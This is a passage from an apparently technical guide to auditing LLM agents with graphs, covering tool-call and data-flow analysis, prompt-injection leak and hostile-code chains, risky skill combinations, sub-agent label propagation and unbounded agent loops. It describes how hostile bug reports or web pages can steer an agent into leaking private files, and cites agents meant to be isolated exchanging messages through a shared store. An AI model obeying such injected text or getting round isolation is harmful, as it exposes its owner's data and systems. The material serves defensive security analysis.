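The result, ADG = ⟨ACDG, ACFG, ADFG⟩, combines three graphs over the same nodes. ACDG shows which parts belong together, ACFG shows which agent can start which tool or agent, and ADFG shows where data can travel. AgentFlow reports a risk when prompt text can reach an agent through ADFG, the agent can reach a sensitive tool through ACFG, and the agent's data can enter that tool's arguments.

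AgentFlow includes everything the program permits because the model's choices are unknown in advance. Within a single agent, this means assuming an edge between every pair of tools, so AgentFlow's graph of the seven-tool assistant would rule out very little. The method is more useful for programs with several agents that have different tools, where handoffs and shared sessions determine what can reach what.

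Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs from GitHub, and it flagged 238 of them. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 false reports, the path was real but the tool at the end was less dangerous than its label suggested. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators. Better labels would remove these reports, though an analyst looking for leaks would want to keep the file readers as sources of private data.

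The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine missed risks. Most of the programs went unflagged, so even at this rate AgentFlow could be missing more risks than it finds, depending on how many of the unflagged ones have powerful tools.

AgentFlow still recovers far more edges than Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, two simpler tools that mostly read the explicit structure of the code. In a sample of 60 projects, it produced a median of 28 edges per project, compared with two for Agentic Radar and none for Agent-Wiz. However, AgentFlow handles only Python, and its catalogue needs updating whenever a framework changes. It is also less effective on agents built without a framework's standard constructs.

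### Guards, trust boundaries and flagged operations

If the assistant's owner must approve every send_message call, the analyst marks a guard on the five edges into send_message. The drawing then shows that the five edges into fetch_page, the other outbound tool, are unguarded. The analyst also marks trust boundaries on edges such as the one from read_issue to write_file, where a stranger's text enters the owner's repository.

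AgentSecGraph, the static analyser that *Beyond Predefined Sinks* introduced in October 2026, tries to recover this information from code. It finds each operation that could do harm, such as running a command or writing a file, and builds a small graph around it instead of one graph of the whole agent. Each graph records where the operation's input may come from, whether that input crosses a trust boundary and which guards may apply.

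This context matters because the same operation can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another. The paper illustrates this with three tools that contain an identical command-execution operation. In the first, the agent's argument reaches the command. The second replaces the argument with a fixed value, so the agent cannot influence the command. The third passes the argument on but appears to check it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that searches only for command execution would flag all three alike.

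AgentSecGraph examined 67 public repositories of agent code and found 23,866 candidate operations. For 41.15% of them, it found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied value may reach the operation, and for 12.88% it found signs of a guard. The rates varied widely by type of operation.

| Type of operation | Candidates | Evidence of a source | Evidence of a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.14% | 12.61% |
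| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.28% | 11.57% |
| Deleting files | 583 | 40.31% | 51.29% |
| Sending messages or email | 164 | 42.68% | 19.51% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.28% | 1.37% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 1.87% | 2.21% |
| All types | 23,866 | 41.15% | 12.88% |

These figures measure what the analyser could find, not how dangerous the operations are. External tool calls are the largest group, but the analyser found little evidence of either kind for them, probably because much of the relevant code runs elsewhere or the program assembles the call at runtime. The low figures for these calls therefore don't show that the calls are safe.

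An operation can be sensitive and reproducible without being a vulnerability. In a separate reference set, the study confirmed 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories through controlled tests, some of which replaced the real external effect with a harmless stand-in. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one more was awaiting disclosure to the developers. In the other 20, guards or the way people use the software meant that the behaviour did not qualify as a vulnerability under the tested conditions. The study did not draw these cases at random, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of flagged operations are real flaws. For each flagged operation, an analyst should ask who controls the input, what the guard checks and who can reach the operation in the deployed system.

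The guard evidence needs the same caution, because AgentSecGraph records that a check is present, not whether it works. In a test on nine further cases, its graphs preserved 41 of 45 known facts about the operations' context. The four lost facts were all confirmations that an operation had no guard, which the graph had no way to record. A missing guard in such a graph can therefore mean either that none exists or that the analyser failed to find one. Analysts who draw their own graphs can avoid this ambiguity by marking "checked, none found".

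Automatic marking of trust boundaries remains unproven. AgentSecGraph, which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports identical counts for sources, dependencies and boundary crossings, and does not claim to have measured the accuracy of the crossings independently.

### Missing edges

Missing edges are worse than false ones, which only waste some of an analyst's time. When an edge is missing, every path through it disappears from the graph and the agent looks safer than it is. Edges tend to go missing in a few predictable places.

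Page fetches are easy to overlook as sinks because people think of them as a way to read. *ChainFuzzer* does count functions that fetch web addresses as sinks, but only because an attacker might use them to send requests to internal machines. The analyst has to check separately whether the address could carry private data out. Matching can also miss the edge from read_file to fetch_page. The model can assemble the address itself from whatever the file contains, so a rule that looks for a complete web address in the earlier result would not find one.

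Shared storage can connect agents that have no other link. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared store. A graph based on the intended design would have had no edges between them. Analysts should therefore list every store that each agent can reach, including caches and temporary folders that no tool description mentions. If two agents can both read from and write to the same store, the graph needs an edge in each direction between them.

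Code that an agent runs can act without another tool call. When the assistant calls run_tests, the test code can open private files and, if the machine has network access, send them out. The model never calls read_file or send_message, so the trace contains only a test run. The run_tests node needs a label for everything its process is allowed to do, which makes it both a private source and an outbound tool unless a sandbox prevents both. Static analysers have similar trouble with code that wraps tools. Wang and colleagues attribute most of AgentFlow's nine missed risks to custom command wrappers, functions that bundle several tools, and tools that the program attaches at runtime.

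An agent can also create a dangerous connection outside the code under analysis. *Skills* are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of task, and the agent starts a skill's code by writing a command. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that hostile content in that command may execute in the agent's shell (the program that interprets commands) before the skill's own code starts. The graph needs a node for the shell as well as one for the skill, because an analyst could inspect every line of the skill and find no path from a source to a sink.

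Combining methods recovers some of these edges. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a single graph that holds an agent's capabilities, its actual calls, what it reads from and writes to persistent storage, and what passes between agents. An analyst can use this graph to look for data that moved between two tools in a real run even though the static graph has no edge between them. Each case reveals a missing edge, and often a whole type of connection that the static method misses.

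Traces don't show connections that no run has used yet, so the analyst has to decide what to assume about code that can't be read. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner for skills that makes a cautious assumption. If text from a web page goes into a function that the scanner can't interpret, the scanner treats the result as still dependent on that page. This adds some false edges, but it prevents an unreadable function from hiding a dangerous path.

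## Finding dangerous paths and combinations

The assistant's graph connects 35 pairs of tools, but an attack usually takes several calls, and n tools allow nᵏ ordered sequences of k calls. Seven tools give 7³ = 343 sequences of three calls and 5,764,801 sequences of eight, the length of the bug repair described earlier. Limiting the search to sequences that follow the graph's edges helps only a little, since it leaves 174 of the 343 three-call sequences. Analysts therefore search backwards from the harm.

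### Backward search

A backward search begins at a sink and follows edges in reverse until it reaches a source. The counts below leave out ask_subagent at first. They also assume that a sandbox keeps test code away from private data and the network.

run_tests does harm if it executes a stranger's code. The only edges into run_tests come from write_file and run_tests itself. Four tools have edges into write_file, and two of them, read_issue and fetch_page, return untrusted text. This gives two execution chains, read_issue → write_file → run_tests and fetch_page → write_file → run_tests.

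For a leak to occur, untrusted text must prompt the agent to send private data through an outbound tool. The search works backward from the two outbound tools, fetch_page and send_message, to read_file, the only private source, and then to the two untrusted sources. This gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 leak chains.

| Harm | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | read_issue | read_file | send_message |
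| Leak | read_issue | read_file | fetch_page |
| Leak | fetch_page | read_file | send_message |
| Leak | fetch_page | read_file | fetch_page |
| Hostile code | read_issue | write_file | run_tests |
| Hostile code | fetch_page | write_file | run_tests |

The fourth chain uses fetch_page twice, first to bring in the instruction and then to carry the data out.

The list lets the owner compare what each tool's removal would achieve.

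| Tool removed | Leak chains left | Execution chains left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| send_message | 2 | 2 |
| fetch_page | 1 | 1 |
| read_issue | 2 | 1 |
| read_file | 0 | 2 |
| write_file or run_tests | 4 | 0 |

Removing send_message, the most obvious route for data to leave, still leaves two chains that leak data through fetch_page. No single removal eliminates all six chains. Removing read_file would stop the leaks, but the assistant needs to read code to repair it.

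The six chains are the shortest, and longer versions exist. For example, the assistant could copy a stranger's text into a file with write_file, read that file, and then open a private file that the text names. A rule that forbids read_file immediately after read_issue would not block this longer chain.

### Taint labels

Analysts can also search forwards with taint labels, which mark data as untrusted or confidential. Anything derived from the data inherits the label. On a graph, the analyst labels the sources, copies each tool's labels along its outgoing edges, and repeats this until no tool gains a new label.

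In the assistant's graph, read_issue and fetch_page start with the untrusted label and read_file with the confidential one. After one round, every tool except run_tests has both labels. run_tests gets them in the second round, through write_file. The analysis correctly marks every sink as exposed, but it is too coarse to show which calls to block.

Labels are more informative when a program attaches them to the actual data in a run. If the assistant has read only clean repository files, its outgoing message has the confidential label but not the untrusted one. The labels also need to persist in carriers, so that a stranger's text in a repository file still has both labels when read_file returns it a week later.

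### The labels of a sub-agent

Suppose the owner removes fetch_page, read_file and send_message from the main assistant but leaves ask_subagent, which starts a copy of the assistant that still has all seven tools. The main assistant reads a hostile bug report and passes the request in it to the copy, which reads a private file and sends it out. The main assistant's trace contains only read_issue and ask_subagent. An analyst who labelled ask_subagent only as "starts an agent" would find no chain of calls that leaks data.

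The ask_subagent tool therefore needs the labels of everything the sub-agent can reach, including through its own sub-agents. The analyst adds labels level by level until a level has no new ones. This always ends, even if the agents can start one another forever, because there are only a few labels.

With its full labels, ask_subagent counts as an untrusted source, a private source, an outbound tool, a writer and an executor. The number of three-call leak chains then rises from 4 to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, and the number of execution chains from 2 to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Most of the added chains are redundant, because a single ask_subagent call can do everything in them. A sub-agent whose only tool is read_issue would need only the untrusted-source label.

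### Conjunctive dependencies

In the four leak chains, the stranger's text comes first, but the order can vary. The assistant might open a private file for a legitimate repair and read the hostile bug report afterwards. Both are then in its context, and the next outbound call can leak the file. The leak requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An outcome that requires several capabilities together is called a conjunctive dependency.

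A rule about pairs of calls handles such a dependency badly. The table compares a rule that bans read_file followed by send_message with one that blocks an outbound call once the run has included both untrusted content and private data.

| Run | Ban on the pair | Rule on all three |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has the assistant send a colleague a summary of a file | Blocks | Allows |
| A hostile bug report prompts a leak through send_message | Blocks | Blocks |
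| A hostile bug report prompts a leak through fetch_page | Allows | Blocks |
| The assistant repairs a stranger's honest bug report and sends a message about it | Blocks | Blocks |

The three-part rule allows the owner's summary and blocks the route through fetch_page. It stops only runs in which a stranger could have caused a leak. It still stops some legitimate runs, such as the one in the last row, because it cannot detect whether the stranger's text had any effect.

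Conjunctive dependencies can also arise in the data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies sensitive conclusions that follow from two or more tool results together but not from any single one. An agent can draw such a conclusion during an ordinary task, without an attacker or a compromised tool. Harm can also occur without data leaving the organisation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a database tool that passes confidential records to a planning tool with weaker access controls, even though each tool follows its own policy.

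### Hypergraphs and closure

An ordinary edge joins two nodes, so it cannot directly express a condition that requires three nodes together. A directed hypergraph can, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies this structure to agents. The hypergraph is a pair H = (V, E), where V is a set of capabilities and E is a set of rules. Each rule (S, T) has a set of preconditions S and a non-overlapping set of results T. When every member of S is present, the rule fires and adds every member of T.

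Seven rules describe the assistant without ask_subagent.

| Rule | Preconditions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_issue | untrusted text |
| 2 | fetch_page | untrusted text, way out |
| 3 | read_file | private data |
| 4 | send_message | way out |
| 5 | untrusted text, private data, way out | leak |
| 6 | untrusted text, write_file | hostile file |
| 7 | hostile file, run_tests | hostile code runs |

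The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can enlarge. To compute it, the analyst starts with C₀ = A and forms each Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ the results of every rule whose preconditions are all in Cᵢ, until the set stops growing.

If the owner has removed send_message, the starting set is A = {read_issue, fetch_page, read_file, write_file, run_tests}, and the closure takes three steps:

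1. Rules 1, 2 and 3 fire and add untrusted text, a way out and private data.
2. Rules 5 and 6 fire and add the leak and a hostile file.
3. Rule 7 fires and adds the execution of hostile code.

Rule 4 never fires because send_message is missing. The closure has 11 members, including both harms. If the owner also removes fetch_page, rule 5 has no way to send data out, so the leak disappears, but hostile code can still run.

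Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of its missing preconditions, so it doesn't have to recheck every rule at each step. It lowers the counter whenever one of those preconditions appears, and the rule fires when the counter reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the running time is O(n + mk), so it grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph. For the assistant, n + mk is 12 + 7 × 3 = 33.

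The closure also reduces the six chains to four minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of tools that become safe if any one member is removed:

- fetch_page and read_file
- read_issue, read_file and send_message
- read_issue, write_file and run_tests
- fetch_page, write_file and run_tests

The first set needs only two tools because fetch_page can both bring in untrusted text and send data out. Under these rules, an agent is unsafe exactly when it has every tool in at least one of the four sets.

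The method has two limits. First, it assumes that the agent never loses a capability. This suits an agent whose context keeps everything it has read, but it overstates the danger if the program clears the context between steps. Second, the closure depends on the rules the analyst wrote. If rule 2 omitted the way out, the set of fetch_page and read_file would look safe.

### Two safe sets can be unsafe together

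A set of capabilities A is safe if its closure contains no member of F, the set of forbidden capabilities, or cl(A) ∩ F = ∅. Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

The proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure, so both are safe. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

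The same thing can happen when an owner merges two restricted assistants. One has read_issue and send_message, so it can read untrusted text and send data out, but it has no access to private data. The other has only read_file. Neither can leak private data alone, but an agent with all three tools can. Two MCP servers that were approved separately may therefore still be unsafe for one agent to use together. An analyst can check for this by computing the closure of the combined set, which takes little computation if the analyst knows the rules.

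Spera describes the theorem as the first formal proof for this setting but acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Logicians and researchers on concurrent systems knew equivalent results, and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera also calls the counterexample intentionally minimal. Spera declares a provisional patent on the methods, and so has a commercial interest in their being seen as important.

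The paper's claim that the failure "cannot arise in pairwise graph models" is true under Spera's definition of those graphs, in which an edge means that having one capability is enough to obtain another. An edge in a tool-call graph means only that one tool can influence another. The tool-call graph therefore does contain the path from read_issue through read_file to send_message, but it also flags harmless combinations. Spera concedes that an ordinary graph can express a conjunction if the analyst adds an auxiliary node for it.

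Two of the secondary theorems appear to be wrong. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean, as most computer scientists believe, that the problem has no efficient general solution. But by the paper's definition, the analyst only has to check that B is unsafe and that removing any one member makes it safe. This takes |B| + 1 closure computations, or three for the set of fetch_page and read_file. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be exponentially many. If a harm needs ten ingredients and two different tools can supply each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets.

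The three-capability example contradicts the other theorem, which states that the gain from adding a capability never increases as the set grows. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f. Spera's performance guarantee for choosing capabilities greedily, one at a time, depends on this theorem. The main theorem and the closure algorithm depend on neither claim.

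### How common dangerous combinations are

Spera examined 900 recorded or planned tool sequences from two public benchmarks to find out whether conjunctive dependencies occur in practice. At least one appeared in 383 of the sequences, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

This figure covers steps that needed several earlier capabilities together, and most of those steps may be harmless. Booking a trip, for example, needs both a price and a visa check. The result suggests that models of tool use should be able to represent such joint requirements, but it does not show that 42.6% of agents are unsafe. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a 10% sample. Spera plans a replication on two more benchmarks but lists those results as pending.

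Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring danger in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They collected 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub, recorded which of eight capabilities each appeared to have, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. On their own, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination, and these formed 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills. A scanner then combined the capabilities of the two skills in each pair and flagged 22.25% of the pairs.

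Most of the flags were false alarms. The scanner identified capabilities by matching patterns in code and descriptions, so it often credited a skill with something it could not do. Two language models and then a human reviewer examined 200 flagged cases, each a pair of skills and one forbidden combination. After weighting for how often each combination occurred, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of such cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). They also estimated that about 4% of all pairs of individually safe skills are risky together, although this figure depends on an extra assumption about how the cases overlap.

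A small percentage can still affect many users, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of skills. An agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs. If its owner picked the skills at random from the 651, a 4% rate would give between seven and eight risky pairs on average. Users don't choose skills at random, so this is only a rough estimate.

A model also may not use a risky combination that is available to it. When Wang, Qian and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download call in all 39 trials and the full sequence in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that kept the request fixed, compliance was highest with no skills installed. Installed skills determine what an agent can reach, but in these trials the choice of model had more influence on the agent's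 behavior.

### When agents can create agents and grant rights

A closure is quick to compute because the list of capabilities is fixed and rules only add to what the agent has. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems without these restrictions. Its model is a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each object, and the permitted rights in each cell. If certain rights are present, a command can add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some series of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before.

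They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. Each process represents one cell of the machine's tape, and rights record the symbol in that cell and the machine's current state. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new process whenever the tape needs to grow. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that will happen.

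The result matters for platforms where agents can create other agents and pass them permissions under programmable conditions. If those conditions are as expressive as the 1976 commands, no single checker can give a correct answer for every configuration. A cap on the number of agents makes the question decidable, but not necessarily easy. Harrison and colleagues found that the problem is complete for polynomial space even when no command can create new objects, which means that solving it probably takes exponential time.

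The theorem does not show that any particular agent is impossible to check. Harrison and colleagues made this point and gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a specific system, presented by another group in 1976, whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 paper, both in secondary results.

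The assistant's sub-agents are easy to analyze because each copy has the same seven tools and cannot receive new rights, so one set of labels covers them all. The analysis becomes harder if a designer lets agents grant arbitrary permissions.

### Secure components that leak when connected

The other older result concerns what an observer can infer. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied whether security properties survive when engineers connect systems. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, which McCullough co-wrote, give an example with two systems that handle both secret and public events. They call a system secure if its public events never let an observer rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

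System A handles secret inputs and outputs, sends a public "stop" signal, and then publicly outputs whether the number of secret events before the signal was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the inputs, because A can always add a secret output that changes the answer. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal from elsewhere. Both systems are secure by the definition.

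An engineer then connects A and B so that each system's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's stop signal goes to B. Every secret message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret input arrives from outside, A and B give the same answer. If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one secret input came from outside, so the combined system is not secure.

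Proving each agent tool's confidentiality is therefore not enough if the proof relies on a property that can be lost when tools are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property that survives connection, called restrictiveness. Roughly, restrictiveness requires that secret inputs never change the part of a system's state that determines its public behaviour. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference, a related property, survives composition when there is no feedback between the components, and they gave a method for composing systems that have feedback. An agent loop has feedback because each tool's result returns to the model that chooses the next call.

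The result does not imply that every pair of secure tools will leak, and the example reveals very little. But the language model is unlikely to satisfy a property such as restrictiveness, because a private file in its context can change anything it writes afterwards. Engineers can still try to prove such properties for the tools and the surrounding code.

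## Checking that every loop has a limit

Feedback also lets an agent run forever, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Suppose a checker could predict this correctly for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Harrison and colleagues relied on the same fact in their proof about permissions. Agents are even harder to predict because their loops also depend on model output and tool results.

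Analysts therefore ask the narrower question of whether every feedback path has an effective bound. A feedback path is a cycle in the graph along which execution can return to an earlier model, tool or agent call. An effective bound is a limit that stops a feedback path regardless of what the model or a tool returns. If every feedback path has an effective bound and each call ends, the agent must stop, and the analyst doesn't have to predict when. An agent without such bounds may still stop every time, but only because of what its model and tools happen to return.

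### Exits and bounds

Almost every loop has an exit, a condition that ends it, but an exit is an effective bound only if neither the model nor a tool can keep the condition from being met. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's software library for building agents (the Agents SDK), describes a loop with one exit that the model can delay and one that it can't. The loop ends normally when the model gives a final answer and requests no tools, so the model can keep it running by requesting more. The program also counts the turns and ends the loop with an error when they exceed a maximum.

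The difference is easy to miss, because a loop with an ordinary exit works well in testing. These conditions might end a repair by the seven-tool assistant:

| Condition | What decides it | Effective bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without asking for a tool | The model | No |
| The tests pass | A tool result | No |
| The conversation fills the context window | The program, which may shorten the conversation and continue | No |
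| The program has counted 20 model turns | A counter | Yes |
| An hour has passed | A clock | Yes, if the program can interrupt a call in progress |

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found a loop in the GitHub project bisheng whose only exit depends on the model. The code keeps calling the model as long as the model's reply gives "tool calls" as its reason for finishing. When the model requests a web search, the code adds two messages to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. When the model requests any other tool, a break statement ends only an inner loop over the requested tools, and the outer loop calls the model again. The outer loop therefore never ends if the model keeps requesting searches.

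### Finding the cycles that no bound covers

Hou and colleagues call such failures infinite agentic loops, and in July 2026 they introduced IAL-Scan, a static analyser that searches for them. An analyst can follow the same procedure by hand:

1. **Find the cycles.** Draw the graph without the edges that leave a loop, and find its strongly connected components. These are groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. A component with several nodes, or one node with an edge to itself, contains a cycle.
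2. **Keep the ones that matter.** A cycle matters if the agent can enter it and it repeats something costly, such as a model or tool call, or adds to stored data such as the conversation. IAL-Scan discards loops that merely parse text or step through pages of results.
3. **Identify what controls continuation.** This might be a counter, the model's output, a tool result, an error or the state of an outside system.
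4. **Check that a bound covers the whole cycle.** A limit somewhere near the loop is not enough.

The assistant's table of direct and indirect edges is unsuitable for step 1 because it shows only data flow. In that table, send_message has no outgoing edges and so appears in no cycle, although the assistant could send the same message a hundred times. The analyst needs a control-flow graph with a node for the model, an edge from the model to each tool, and an edge from each tool back to the model. In this graph, the model and all seven tools form one component.

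For step 4, the analyst can delete every edge that a limit counts and search for cycles again. A turn limit counts each return to the model, so deleting those edges removes every cycle within one agent. The ask_subagent tool is an exception, because each copy starts with a new turn count. So the assistant also needs a limit on how deeply copies can start further copies.

This deletion test works only if the limit's counter never resets during the task.

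### Inner limits, outer loops and nested retries

Suppose the owner gives the assistant a limit of 10 turns and writes a script that restarts it whenever the tests still fail. Each run ends after at most 10 turns, but if a test can never pass, the script starts new runs forever. The outer cycle includes the turn limit, but each restart resets the counter to zero. To limit that cycle, the owner must count the restarts or set one budget for all the runs.

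OpenAI's Agents SDK makes it easy to build a similar arrangement by accident. A developer can offer one agent to another as a tool, and the SDK's public source code shows that each such call starts its own run with its own turn limit. If the inner run reaches its limit, the calling model by default receives the error as text and can call the inner agent again. The outer agent's turn limit eventually stops this, unless the developer has disabled it.

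Even when every layer has a limit, the limits multiply. Suppose a tool tries a failing web request four times, the framework runs the failing tool four times, and a script attempts the whole task four times. If the request always fails, the server receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests, although no single setting exceeds four. In general, layers that allow a₁, a₂, …, aₖ attempts permit a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ calls at the lowest layer. Some settings count only the retries after the first attempt, so a value of three in each layer can also mean 64 calls.

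Turn limits multiply when agents are nested. If each agent is limited to 10 turns and calls the next agent once per turn, two levels allow 10 + 100 = 110 model calls and three levels allow 1,110. An analyst should therefore check that each limit exists and calculate the total for the whole system.

### What the limits in common frameworks count

Most frameworks provide a limit, but they count different things.

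| Software | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | max_turns | Model turns in one run, each with all the tool calls it requests |
| LangGraph | recursion_limit | Steps through the developer's graph |
| CrewAI | max_iter | Iterations of an agent's loop |
| Claude Code | Sub-agent depth | Layers of sub-agents below the main conversation |

The Agents SDK allows 10 turns if the developer sets no limit, according to OpenAI's release notes for version 0.16.0. The same version lets developers switch the limit off, so an analyst can't assume that every agent built with the SDK has one.

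LangGraph, a framework in which developers arrange an agent's work as a graph, also has a default limit. Despite its name, recursion_limit counts steps, not depth of nesting. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* documents the error that ends a run when its steps are used up. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates the usual cause with two nodes that each lead to the other, but notes that a complex graph can reach the limit without a fault. In that case the caller can raise the limit, and the page's example sets it to 1,000. Raising the limit is reasonable for a long task, but if the cause is a faulty cycle, the run will repeat the cycle more times and cost more before it fails.

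A model can request several tool calls in one turn, so a turn limit does not cap the total number of calls, just as Claude Code's depth limit does not cap the number of sub-agents. With a 10-turn limit, the seven-tool assistant could still send 200 messages by requesting 20 in each turn. TanStack's *maxIterations*, which documents a similar limit in another library, warns about this and recommends a separate check before each tool call for developers who need to limit total calls.

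Limits can also stop useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes losing an agent's output when it reached the turn limit. The developer caught the error and retried, but the agent reached the limit again. Retrying is understandable, but without a cap on retries, the program can loop indefinitely despite the turn limit. The Agents SDK has a safer option that lets the developer supply a function to return a controlled final answer when the turns run out.

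### Cycles through an MCP server

Calls in the Model Context Protocol usually go from the client to the server. The sampling feature also lets a server request output from the client's model, for example to summarise a document while the server handles a tool call. This creates a cycle in which the model calls a tool, the tool's server requests model output, and the client calls a model again.

The main agent's turn limit may not cover this cycle. A server could request output 50 times while it handles one tool call, and the main agent would still have used only one turn. A hostile server could do this to run up the owner's bill. If the model that answers these requests can also call tools, it might call the same server, which could request output again, and each round would add another level of nesting.

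The client needs to count sampling requests across the whole task and limit how deeply they can nest. A limit inside the server is not enough, because the server may belong to someone else. Support for sampling differs between clients and protocol versions, so the analyst has to check what the deployed client accepts, and can omit the sampling cycle only if the client refuses these requests.

### Unbounded loops in real projects

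Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 GitHub projects, all Python applications built with at least one of eight agent frameworks. The analyser found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. The team then used GPT-5.5 to check extracts of the code around the ambiguous candidates and discard those that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

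| Failure pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

One of the failures is in ai-virtual-assistant, a project published by NVIDIA. The function that calls the model works as follows:

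1. It enters a loop that has no stopping condition of its own.
2. It sends the conversation and the list of tools to the model.
3. If the reply contains a tool call or usable text, the function returns it and the loop ends.
4. If the reply contains neither, the function adds a message asking for a real answer and goes back to step 2.

The developer presumably expected empty replies to be rare and one reminder to be enough. But if the model keeps returning empty replies, which can happen without an attacker, nothing in the function stops the loop, and each call costs slightly more because the conversation has grown. Ending the loop after three empty replies would fix the problem.

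A framework's limit may not stop a loop like this. If a developer uses such a function as one node in a LangGraph graph, every repetition happens inside a single step, so the step count does not rise. This could partly explain why 23 of the 68 failures were in LangGraph projects even though LangGraph has a default limit.

All six false reports were about real feedback paths that had effective limits. The analyser missed these limits because, for example, the counter was outside the loop's body or the limit was a framework default.

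The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, not by making the agents run forever, so the 68 cases are loops that could continue indefinitely, and how often they do is unknown. The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of how common the problem is because IAL-Scan may have missed many cases.

The comparison with other methods gives limited information about what Hou and colleagues' method missed. They gave the same task to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and to a program that sent Python files to a model one at a time. All three methods used GPT-5.5 and had 180 seconds per project.

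| Method | Reports | Share of the 68 failures found | Projects that hit a time or error limit | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Codex | 140 | 50 | 75 | 141,900 |
| Model reading single files | 183 | 23 | 1 | 18,100 |

IAL-Scan was far cheaper and gave fewer false alarms. But its perfect score in the third column was guaranteed, because the 68 failures were the ones it had already found. The short time limit also put Codex at a disadvantage, and the file-by-file program saw only part of the code. The researchers checked 239 places that only the other two methods had flagged and confirmed seven more failures. With these included, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known failures, or about 91%.

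Even this figure covers only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate. The researchers did not run the other methods on the remaining 6,285 projects, so the study cannot show how many failures IAL-Scan missed there. They also describe no manual review of the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded, except where another method flagged the same place, so some of those candidates may be real failures.

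The filtering step is also unstable. The analyser produced the same 340 candidates on every run, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs. When other models replaced GPT-5.5, it kept between 41 and 54. A team checking one important agent should therefore review all the candidates by hand, since a single project rarely has many.

### Building the limit into the language

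A language designer can make unbounded loops impossible to write, instead of searching finished code for missing limits. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for composing agents, and all recursion in that language has a limit. It adds model calls, tool calls and memory to the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that builds every program from functions.

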